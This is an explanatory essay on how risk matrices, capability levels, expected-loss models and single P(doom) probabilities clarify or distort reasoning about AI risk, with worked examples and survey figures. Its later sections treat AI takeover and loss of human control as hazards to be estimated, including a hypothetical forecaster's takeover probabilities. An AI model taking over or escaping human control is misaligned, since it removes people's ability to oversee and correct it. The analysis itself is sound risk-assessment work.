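# When Quasi-Quantitative Frameworks Clarify or Mislead Reasoning About AI Risk

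## What quasi-quantitative frameworks are and how to judge them

A quasi-quantitative framework expresses judgments as numbers, ranks, levels or positions on a graph without a full measurement procedure. The 0-to-10 pain scale that nurses use is an example. People who argue about AI risk mainly use four kinds: grids that cross likelihood with severity, single probabilities of catastrophe, numbered levels of model capability, and diagrams that divide possible futures into regions.

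Quasi-quantitative frameworks are appealing because developers and governments have to decide what to build and what to allow, even though some AI hazards have no track record from which to count failures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives loss of control over an AI system as an example. Scores make risks easy to compare and add up, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues warn that they can also hide uncertainty and suggest a precision that nobody has.

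### One hazard in four forms

An amateur could use an AI model to write phishing emails, which trick employees into giving up passwords or paying false invoices. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models this attack and eight others. A risk manager could place the hazard on a grid, in the cell for "likely" and "moderate damage". A forecaster could give a 30% chance that such attacks will cost companies more than a stated sum next year. A developer could assign its model to cyber level 2, which it has defined as substantial help to people without training. A researcher could draw a diagram with the skill of AI models on the horizontal axis and the strength of email defences on the vertical axis, add a line between manageable and unmanageable losses, and mark the present as a dot near that line.

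These four statements differ in meaning. The percentage applies to an event with a date, so people can later check whether it happened. The capability level describes only the model, so it would stay at 2 even if every company abolished passwords tomorrow and the losses fell to zero. The dot means little until someone explains why the line is where it is. To convert one form into another, an analyst needs more facts or guesses, such as how many amateurs would try and how well their targets defend themselves.

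The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models. It allows them to report a risk as a single word such as "moderate", as a pair of words from a grid, or as a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

### Ranks and quantities

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. By 1940 its 19 members still disagreed, mostly about what "measurement" means. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed resolving the dispute by counting any assignment of numerals by a consistent rule as measurement. He then sorted scales by how much one can change the numerals without losing information.

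| Scale | What the numerals convey | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which class a thing belongs to | Any one-to-one swap | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Mohs scale of mineral hardness |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Kelvin, kilograms, dollars |

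An object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Stevens later put probability on a stricter, "absolute" scale, which has a natural unit and allows no change of numerals.

Now take a company whose staff rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A hazard with likelihood 4 and severity 5 scores 20. If the 4 meant four attacks a year and the 5 meant $5 million per attack, 20 would be a quantity, $20 million a year, and it would be twice $10 million a year in any currency. But if 4 means only "the second-highest label", another rising series of numerals would record the same judgment just as well. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists several codings for the same five labels, from "very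 low" to "very high". Three of them give these products:

| Likelihood, severity | Coded 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Coded 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Coded 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, very high | 20 | 12 | 128 |
| Low, very high | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Low, medium | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Very high, very low | 5 | 0 | 16 |

The top hazard's score is two, three or four times the score of the hazard below it, depending on the coding, and the choice of coding carries no information about either hazard. The bottom two hazards switch places under the last coding. The order of two hazards is certain to stay the same under every coding only if one ranks at least as high as the other on both labels and higher on one, and all the numerals are positive.

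Stevens was less strict about this than many people who cite him. He conceded that averaging ranks often leads to fruitful results, and he attributed the error to unequal steps between ranks, so nearly equal steps do little harm. Multiplication also needs a true zero, which is why the shift from 1–5 to 0–4 caused problems above. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject the typology as a guide to practice. So a ban on all arithmetic with ranks is probably too strong. But anyone who defends a score of 20 should check whether the conclusion holds under a different coding, which takes a minute.

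### Risk as expected loss

The word "risk" has at least five technical senses, by the count of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). It can mean an unwanted event, the cause of that event, or its probability. In many disciplines the standard sense is now expected loss, which entered risk analysis with an American study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975. To compute it, an analyst multiplies the probability of each possible bad outcome by its severity and adds up the results:

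expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

where each p is a probability and each L the size of the corresponding loss.

For the cyberattacks in their study, Murray and colleagues calculate expected annual loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. In an invented example, 1,000 amateurs who each run 20 phishing campaigns a year, succeed 0.5% of the time and take $10,000 per success cause an expected loss of $1 million a year. If AI doubled their success rate and let each of them run 30 campaigns, the expected loss would rise to $3 million. Multiplication is legitimate here because every factor is a count, a rate or a sum of money and the product has a unit, although the values of the factors may not be known.

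Expected loss also leaves out some moral considerations. A 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies gives 0.001 expected deaths, while a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die gives 0.0005. Someone who minimises expected deaths must therefore choose the second risk, even if they want to avoid large disasters. The same rule favours exposing one person to a 90% chance of death over exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each, since 0.9 is less than 1. An analyst can give large disasters more weight by treating fifty deaths as more than fifty times as bad as one, but consent is harder to include. Dropping a brick from a roof without looking differs morally from aiming it at someone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk argues that a list of outcomes and their probabilities can't fully capture what is wrong with imposing a danger on people.

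A few extreme cases can also account for most of an average. When Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts about ransomware (attacks that lock up a victim's data for payment) at small firms, the resulting distribution of losses from AI-assisted attacks was so lopsided that at least three quarters of the values fell below the mean. A reader who saw only the mean would overestimate the losses in a typical year.

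### Frequency, belief and keeping score

A probability of 0.5% can be a frequency, as when 100 out of 20,000 phishing campaigns succeed. It can also be a degree of belief, which is how confident a person is that something is true or will happen. A frequency requires a reference class, a set of similar cases to count. Engineers have one for the failures of a valve with decades of documented use. For a new type of valve, experts have to estimate. For a catastrophe that has never occurred, the probability can only be a degree of belief, though past cases of other kinds may inform it.

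A related distinction separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, such as whether a tired employee opens a particular email. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how much AI help raises the success rate of phishing. Research can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not the uncertainty about how a fair coin will land. An estimate of "50%" doesn't show which kind is involved. A person may give it both for the coin and for a claim they know nothing about, but only the estimate for the claim should change much when evidence arrives.

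Murray and colleagues' distributions for expected annual loss represent epistemic uncertainty. For each quantity, every expert gave a range, picked the likeliest figure within it, and said how sure they were that the range contained the right answer. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew values from that expert's ranges, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. In almost every attack scenario, the curves flattened as the assumed AI became more capable, which seems right for abilities no one had yet observed.

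Judging whether such degrees of belief deserve trust requires comparing them with what happens. A forecaster is calibrated if events given 20% happen about 20% of the time, events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on. Calibration alone is a low standard, so forecasters are usually scored with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and lower is better.

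Suppose phishing succeeds against two of ten companies in a year. Ana gave every company a 20% chance, so her score is (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16. Ben gave 60% to the two companies that fell victim and 10% to the other eight, so his score is (2 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.04. Ana is perfectly calibrated on these ten cases and Ben is not, since all of his 60% events happened and none of his 10% events did. Ben's lower score is still better, because he could tell the vulnerable companies from the safe ones. Someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

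Ten cases are too few to prove much about Ana or Ben, and a single case is nearly useless. If one person gives a catastrophe a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and it does not happen, they score 0.01 and 0.0001. Both scores look excellent, and they barely help us decide who judged better.

### Three uses

People use frameworks to describe the world, to help one party choose an action, or to let several parties act together. A framework can fail at one of these and do another well. A speed limit, for example, describes danger crudely, since the safe speed varies with rain, traffic and the driver, but it lets people act together because everyone can read the sign and police can check compliance.

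Capability levels are arguably in a similar position. Murray and colleagues object that a company which measures only what its model can do has not measured risk, so it cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce risk or whether they suffice. As a description of what these companies measure, this is hard to dispute. They also argue that limits on expected harm would give policymakers a firmer basis for consensus, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. They collected estimates of how much AI increases risk from human security experts and from language models playing that role, and the humans' estimates were far higher, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Two companies could sign the same limit in dollars and then disagree about whether a given model exceeds it. A capability test that both can rerun leaves less room for disagreement. Under the European Commission's chapter,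 developers must normally define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities, may add estimates of risk, and must leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact dollar figures for decisions, and they present the results as illustrations, not forecasts. They published the figures anyway so that experts who disagree could find the precise factor behind their disagreement, which they could not do with a verbal rating.

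### Four tests

Four questions help to judge any of these devices, whichever job it has to do.

A user who ranks hazards in order to treat the worst ones needs, above all, a framework that puts the risks in the right order. Grids can get the order wrong. Krisper describes one that ranks a weekly leak of ten pounds of fuel above a steady drip that loses more than fifty pounds a week. Detailed models can also get it wrong. In the cyber study, the simulated experts sometimes predicted less added risk from an AI that could solve a harder hacking task than from one that could solve only an easier task, even though they were told that the stronger AI could do everything the weaker one could.

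*Do two users mean the same thing by the same output?* One reader may take "unlikely" to mean 2% and another 20%. Two people who quote the same P(doom), informally a person's probability of AI catastrophe, may have different events in mind. Levels have this problem too. The hypothetical level 2 above concerned help to novices, whereas the template wording for a cyber tier that the evaluation nonprofit METR offers developers concerns models that carry out attacks autonomously. Different people would be alarmed for different reasons if they heard that a model "has reached the cyber tier". Stating ranges, dates and definitions removes much of this ambiguity, though it makes sentences longer.

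*Would new evidence change the output?* If no finding could move a rating from "high", the rating reflects the rater's attitude rather than the evidence. Murray and colleagues tied their estimates to scores on two sets of hacking tasks, so they can produce a new estimate for a better model without new interviews. But once an AI solves every task in the set, further progress no longer changes the estimate. The "current" AI in their results also dates from October 2025.

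*Would a different output change what anyone does?* If a company would apply the same safeguards at "high" and at "critical", the distinction between the two ratings makes no difference to safety. The answer depends on the user. An insurer would charge different premiums for expected losses of $1 million and $3 million a year, while a developer deciding whether to release a model might make the same decision either way.

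## Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid that gives a risk rating to each combination of likelihood and severity categories. Road builders, oil companies, armies and hospitals use such grids to decide which hazards to deal with first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some AI developers also include basic matrices in their safety frameworks.

### How people build and read a grid

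JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a magazine summary of research by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, describes how the oil industry usually makes and uses a risk matrix. A team first chooses the number of rows, columns and colours, most often five by five in green, yellow and red. It then lists what could go wrong. For a problem while drilling one section of a well, it might estimate a 40% chance and a cost of $1 million to $5 million. Those two estimates determine the problem's cell in the matrix. Red usually means the company must reduce the risk, yellow that it should monitor the risk and reduce it if possible, and green that it can accept it.

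The UK's National Risk Register plots 95 risks, including floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks, on a five-by-five grid. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the likelihood categories are bands of probability: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Each boundary is five times the one before, so the bands form equal steps on a logarithmic scale. Officials consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, the economy and the environment, and base an impact score from 1 to 5 mainly on the most severe ones. They rate a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen is in the cell for catastrophic impact and a 5–25% chance.

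Readers also need to know the time window to interpret the grid correctly. The likelihood covers two years for malicious acts and five years for everything else, because malicious threats change faster. A cyber attack and a flood that each have a 10% chance over their respective windows share a column, even though the attack's chance is about 5% a year and the flood's is about 2%.

### The only consistent colouring

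In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) asked when the colours of a risk matrix agree with the size of the risks inside it. The size of a risk is its expected loss, which is probability times severity, with both scaled from 0 to 1. Cox set three conditions for agreement, which the Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* works through step by step.

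Weak consistency requires every hazard in a red cell to have a larger product of probability and severity than every hazard in a green cell. Betweenness requires that a hazard pass through some other colour if it moves from green to red as its probability and severity both rise. Consistent colouring would ideally give equal products equal colours, but no grid can do that, because hazards with the same product lie on a falling curve (0.9 × 0.4, 0.6 × 0.6 and 0.4 × 0.9 all make 0.36) that cuts across the straight edges of the cells. Cox therefore applies this condition only to the extremes. A cell is red if it contains products as high as those in other red cells and none as low as those in a green cell, and the reverse holds for green.

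These mild conditions restrict the grid a great deal. A red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose the edge lies at severity 0.6 and both cells cover probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. A hazard just on the green side, with severity 0.59 and probability 0.59, has a product of 0.35. One just on the red side, with severity 0.61 and probability 0.41, has only 0.25. Nor can red appear in the lowest row or column, because products there go down almost to zero. So the grid needs at least three colours. With all three conditions in force, the lowest row and column must be entirely green and the next row and column can't contain red. For a three-colour grid of three by three cells, this leaves one possible colouring:

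| | Severity below ⅓ | Severity ⅓ to ⅔ | Severity above ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability above ⅔ | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Probability ⅓ to ⅔ | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Probability below ⅓ | Green | Green | Green |

The bottom right cell is awkward for anyone concerned with catastrophes. A 30% chance of the worst possible outcome is green, even though its product is 0.30, while a hazard with probability 0.34 and severity 0.34 is yellow with a product of 0.12. The conditions guarantee only that red risks exceed green ones.

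Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A rough count for the grid above shows why the fraction is so small. If hazards are equally common in all nine cells, about 12% of pairs consist of one red and one green hazard, whose order is certain. About 43% share a colour, so the grid can't rank them. In the other 44%, the colours differ by one step, and the ranking is usually right but may be wrong. Cox's figure therefore measures how often a grid's ranking is certain to be right, and doesn't mean that grids get 90% of comparisons wrong.

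### Compressed and inverted risks

One oil industry risk matrix puts all losses above $20 million in its top category. A loss just over $20 million therefore gets the same severity score as one of $50 billion, which is roughly what the Macondo blowout cost BP. Risk analysts call this range compression. It discards information, but it does not by itself rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

A risk matrix misleads when it ranks a smaller risk above a larger one. In a two-by-two grid that splits both axes at 0.5, hazard X, with probability 0.51 and severity 0.51, lands in the top cell. The product of its probability and severity is 0.26. Hazard Y has probability 0.49 and severity 0.99, so its product is 0.49, almost twice as high, but it lands in a medium cell because its probability is just below 0.5.

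Such cases become the norm when severe hazards tend to be improbable. Suppose that probability and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.7 and probability 0.05 has a product of 0.035, and the two-by-two grid rates it medium because its severity is above 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.4 and probability 0.35 has a product of 0.14 but is rated low. Under this assumption, every medium hazard has a smaller product than every low one, so whenever two hazards get different ratings, the matrix ranks them in the wrong order. Tossing a coin would do better, which is why Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" when probability and severity are negatively correlated.

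Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, give a reason to expect negative correlation between probability and severity in practice: people have worked to make the most harmful hazards rare. AI hazards may follow the same pattern, since AI-assisted scams are common and each does limited damage, while a loss of human control over AI would be a single enormous event. But people dispute whether that event is improbable, so the pattern is less certain for AI than for plane crashes.

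Vatanpour and colleagues then tested Cox's worry on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. They took frequencies from Canadian data, assigned severities from 10 to 100,000 by judgment, and found a strong negative correlation between the two (−0.81). The "low" category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix ordered its categories correctly for the twelve real infections. An inversion appeared only after they added four invented hazards that fitted the trend in the data. Two of these were rated medium although their products of frequency and severity were 0.21 and 0.50, while TT virus, with an estimated product of 10, was rated low. The products are also somewhat doubtful, because on the observed data TT virus, which is in the mildest severity category, has a product of 3 and HIV has 0.1.

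The logarithmic axes of that grid probably explain part of its success. If each step on either axis multiplies by ten, the hazards in one cell can differ in expected loss by a factor of up to 100. When hazards are ranked by the sum of their row and column numbers, two hazards whose sums differ by 2 or more are certain to be in the right order, while those whose sums differ by 1 may not be. Multiplying the numbers instead removes this guarantee. Likelihood 1 with severity 5 covers the same range of expected losses as likelihood 3 with severity 3, but the products are 5 and 9. The guarantee for sums holds only if the steps are equal ratios and no category is open-ended.

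### How well real grids work

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched a database of petroleum papers for risk matrices and got 527 results. They dropped papers from before 2000, kept those that recommended a matrix and showed one, and removed repeated examples, which left 30. Most of these coloured their cells inconsistently, and some red cells contained smaller risks than some yellow ones. Five of the 30 used descending scores, where 1 is worst, and the rest used ascending ones. Like other changes in how categories are numbered, this choice can reverse the ranking of two hazards. If likelihood and severity are multiplied on ascending five-point scales, a hazard with likelihood 5 and severity 1 scores 5 and ranks below one with likelihood 2 and severity 3, which scores 6. On descending scales the same hazards score 5 and 12, and the first ranks higher because lower scores are worse.

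*A critical review of risk matrices used in water safety planning* (2023) found similar problems in matrices for drinking water. It compared twelve templates from around the world against criteria drawn from mathematical analysis, and eleven broke at least one. The definitions of likelihood and impact also varied widely. Neither review measured whether these design flaws led people to prioritize the wrong risks.

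A well-built grid can still mislead its readers. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 people in Britain, using the likelihood bands of the National Risk Register and hypothetical floods. In the first, 1,426 people saw the information as an ordinary grid, a grid with square cells, a "logarithmic" grid whose cells grew towards the top right, or a short text. Nearly everyone could tell which risk was more likely, but comparing the sizes of changes was much harder. On 18 such questions, readers of the ordinary grid averaged 7.6 correct answers and readers of the text 7.2, a difference that could easily be chance. Only readers of the logarithmic grid, who averaged 7.75, did reliably better than readers of the text.

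The numbers on the axes made a much bigger difference. In the second experiment, with 1,273 people, some grids had the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and others 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. Although Sutherland and colleagues told everyone that each level was five times the previous one, people with the 1 to 5 labels got 7.6 answers right and people with the geometric labels got 10.4. The advantage persisted after the researchers removed the questions that people could answer just by reading the geometric labels. The 1 to 5 labels can mislead because they make a fall from category 3 to category 1 look like a bigger cut in likelihood than a fall from 4 to 3. The first fall, from 3% to 0.1%, removes about 3 percentage points, while the second, from 15% to 3%, removes 12.

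The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that the boxes of the register's grid grow to reflect a logarithmic impact scale. The 2026 guide still labels the axes 1 to 5. So the government uses the scaled boxes, which helped readers a little, but not the relabelled axes, which helped them a lot.

Colour adds another bias. In studies by the Winton Centre, a research group on risk communication at Cambridge, people preferred measures that moved a risk from one colour to another. This preference was strongest among highly numerate people, who are the most likely to use grids at work. The centre advises leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

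### Why many risk managers keep them

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts all of Cox's criticisms but still defends risk matrices. Talbot, who helped build software for making them, sees them mainly as a way to run a meeting, where the discussion about where a hazard belongs may be worth more than the rating. In one of his examples, a team rates injuries from a leaking kitchen pipe as "unlikely", then checks the records, finds more than seven cases in ten years and raises the rating. The risk is still low, but hiring a plumber is cheap, so they should fix the pipe. Talbot concludes that managers should use the matrix only to decide what deserves attention, and choose remedies by comparing costs and benefits.

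This is a reasonable defence of screening. A team that wants to separate the ten worst hazards from the trivial ones doesn't care whether the third and fourth are in the right order. It needs only weak consistency, which a careful designer can provide. But Talbot, whose grid adds the two ratings, is wrong to say that multiplying them would give the same practical result. Ratings of 1 and 5 rank above ratings of 2 and 3 when added (6 against 5) but below them when multiplied (5 against 6).

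In practice, the alternative to a grid may also be worse. US agencies had to assess the risks of AI to critical infrastructure by January 2024, and the Government Accountability Office found that none of the assessments fully evaluated the level of risk. Most didn't fully identify potential risks, including how likely they were. Filling in even a crude grid would have required the agencies to write down a likelihood and a severity for each hazard.

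Cox recommends caution and careful explanation of the judgments built into a matrix, and he regards matrices as too widespread and convenient to abolish. Krisper would drop them and estimate probabilities and losses directly, which is sensible where someone can supply the numbers. Thomas and his co-authors found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. The defence of matrices therefore rests largely on practitioners' experience. The mathematical criticism shows what can go wrong, but not how often these errors cause harm.

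### Putting AI on the grid

The UK register classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, which officials assess by a separate method instead of placing it in a cell of the matrix. Asked in a parliamentary question whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI, Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. Classing AI this way avoids a dubious rating, but readers can't compare loss of control with a pandemic on the same matrix.

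*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that scores AI hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, with hard-to-detect hazards scoring higher. If each factor has four levels, as the maximum suggests, only 16 of the 64 scores can occur. A likely, catastrophic and obvious hazard would get 4 × 4 × 1 = 16, less than the 18 for a hazard rated 3, 2 and 3. Krisper objects to a similar formula in engineering, arguing that detecting a hazard doesn't make it less severe. Early detection may help people prevent the harm, but that effect belongs in the estimate of likelihood.

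A much more detailed grid comes from Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They define six severity levels by the number of deaths or by equivalent damage, and likelihood levels that each span a factor of ten, down to one in 100 million. A further table gives every combination a risk level from 0 to 9. This is the part of it that covers the more serious hazards:

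| Probability | 700 to 40,000 deaths | 40,000 to 3.5 million | 3.5 to 500 million | Over 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100% | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–10% | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.1–1% | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.01–0.1% | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.001–0.01% | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

Because the categories have numerical limits, one can calculate what each cell contains. The cell for a 0.1–1% chance of 3.5 to 500 million deaths gets a 7. At its lower corner the expected number of deaths is 0.1% of 3.5 million, or 3,500. At its upper corner it is 1% of 500 million, or 5 million. Repeating this for every cell of the full grid, and capping deaths at a world population of 8 billion, gives these ranges for the upper levels:

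| Risk level | Fewest expected deaths | Most expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 350,000 | 8 billion |
| 8 | 4,000 | 80 million |
| 7 | 70 | 5 million |
| 6 | 5 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 350 |

The ranges of expected deaths at different levels overlap heavily. A 15% chance of 1,000 deaths (150 expected deaths) is rated 7, while a 0.08% chance of 300 million deaths (240,000 expected deaths) is rated 6. Giving large disasters extra weight can't justify this order, because the larger disaster has the lower rating. This happens because a step up in severity or likelihood usually adds one level, but a severity step multiplies the deaths by 20 to 143 and a likelihood step multiplies the chance by only 10. The grid works better as a screen, since every hazard at level 9 has more expected deaths than any hazard at level 5 or below.

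The top severity category begins at 500 million deaths and has no upper limit, so the death of one person in sixteen counts the same as the death of everyone. Ratings in this category also stop rising once the probability reaches 1%. If a developer cut the chance of human extinction from 90% to 2%, the rating would stay at 9. Two people who held those estimates would therefore give the same rating and seem to agree.

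Missing data matter less to this grid than one might expect, but that isn't reassuring, because large differences in probability change the level only slightly. For disasters with more than 500 million deaths, the level rises by one for every hundredfold increase in probability, from 6 at one in 100 million to 9 at 1% and above. An assessor who has no idea where in that span the probability lies still knows that the level is between 6 and 9. The level falls below 6 only when the probability is one in a trillion or less, where it drops to 0. The likelihood table doesn't cover probabilities between one in a trillion and one in 100 million.

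The rating also depends on how finely the assessor divides a hazard. A 5% chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people gets a 7. If the assessor instead lists ten separate routes to such an attack, each with a 0.5% chance, each route gets a 6. Matrices have no rule for how many low risks equal a medium one, a limitation listed in an international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote. Wisakanto and colleagues' software does combine the separate ratings in a report card, so the overall result depends heavily on how it combines them.

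Rating severity also requires choosing what to count, which the layout of a matrix cannot settle. In most of Wisakanto and colleagues' severity levels, one death corresponds to $10 million of damage, and their examples of the second level include both a plane crash and a $500 million scam. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that people's appetite for risk may differ significantly if they measure quality of life instead of lives lost.

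Wisakanto and colleagues argue that wide bands suit hazards without failure statistics. They also have assessors record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, which is close to what Cox advised. The weak part is the final level, which omits most of what the assessor worked out. "A 0.01–0.1% chance of 3.5 to 500 million deaths" is longer than "level 6", but it lets a reader see that the hazard could be far worse than many hazards rated level 7.

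Even a pair of likelihood and severity bands forces an assessor to pick one severity for a hazard that could turn out mild or terrible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round survey of 272 experts, avoided this. For each of 24 AI risks, each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. A chart by MIT FutureTech shows the average for every risk and level. An average can hide disagreement, since 10 points for "catastrophic" could mean that all 272 experts gave it 10, or that about 27 were certain of catastrophe and the others ruled it out.

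## What a single probability of AI catastrophe means

P(doom), a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe, is ambiguous because a probability has to refer to a specific event, and people use "doom" for different ones. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. P(doom) still looks more solid than a rating on a grid, because people can multiply probabilities by losses.

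Even a well-defined figure can change as people repeat it. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post and a few paragraphs later described it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", which cut ten years to about four. The new date may have come from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

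### What the number leaves out

A P(doom) estimate is incomplete until someone specifies the event, the date, the conditions it assumes, and whether it reflects only the speaker's own model or also takes other people's views into account.

An "AI catastrophe" can include more than extinction or an AI takeover. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) asked researchers how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been. That could include a future in which everyone survives but lives under a permanent dictatorship.

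Dates and conditions matter just as much. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists several meanings people give the term, including death within 5–10 years, death within 80–200 years, and death shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or of superintelligence. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in May and June 2026 how likely it was that a catastrophe linked to AI would kill over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Assuming slow AI progress, the median expert gave this a 0.08% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the figures were 1% and 10%. The highest estimate is 125 times the lowest, although all four are for the same event.

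A probability of catastrophe "given AGI" also needs a definition of AGI, because definitions differ. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. A survey of AI safety leaders in February 2026 defined it as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A system might meet the first definition years before the second, because many roles involve manual work such as laying bricks or cutting hair.

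### Seven answers from one set of beliefs

Clara, a hypothetical forecaster, thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build AI that outperforms people at nearly every job by 2035, and an 80% chance by 2100. If someone does, she thinks there is a one in three chance that governments will have regulated it strictly. She gives such an AI a 10% chance of taking over under strict regulation and a 40% chance under present policies, for an overall chance of 30%. She thinks a takeover would have a 25% chance of killing everyone and would always destroy most of the future's value. If there is no takeover, she sees a 10% chance that people would use the AI to set up a permanent dictatorship, which would also destroy most of that value. For simplicity, this example assumes that any disaster happens as soon as the AI is built.

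| Question | Clara's answer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI kill everyone by 2035, after averaging her view with that of colleagues who say 0.25%? | 2% | (3.75% + 0.25%) / 2 |
| Will AI kill everyone by 2035? | 3.75% | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.25 |
| Will AI kill everyone by 2100? | 6% | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.25 |
| Will AI take over by 2100? | 24% | 0.8 × 0.3 |
| Will AI take over, if someone builds it? | 30% | ⅓ × 0.1 + ⅔ × 0.4 |
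| Will AI take over, if someone builds it under present policies? | 40% | Given |
| Will most of the future's value be lost, if someone builds it under present policies? | 46% | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 |

Clara could truthfully give any of these as her P(doom), and the largest is 23 times the smallest.

If she learned that governments were certain to regulate AI strictly, her probability of a takeover by 2100 would fall from 24% to 8%, although she would think unregulated AI just as dangerous as before. So someone with a low P(doom) may think that racing ahead would be reckless but expect governments to prevent it.

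Adjusting for other people's views causes double counting when someone later combines the figures. If a colleague gives a takeover by 2100 a 4% chance, Clara might average his figure with her own and report 14%. A journalist who then averages the two published figures gets 9%, which includes the colleague's opinion once directly and again through Clara's figure.

### What public figures and safety leaders have said

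Most well-known estimates leave several of these details unspecified. The figures in this table come from Axios, Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), and the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against using such numbers.

| Person | Figure | Event, as reported | Date, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "P(doom)" | None |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety writer | 95–100% | AI wipes out humanity | None |
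| Elon Musk | About 20% | "P(doom)" | None |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | 0% | AI wipes out humanity | None |

None of the estimates comes with a condition. We can't tell from the table whether Amodei is more worried than Hubinger, because a catastrophic outcome at any time covers many more scenarios than extinction within ten years.

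Other prominent people avoid giving a number. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said any guess would be wild but that doom was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Christiano's statement gives no figure, but it is clearer about the event and its timing than most entries in the table.

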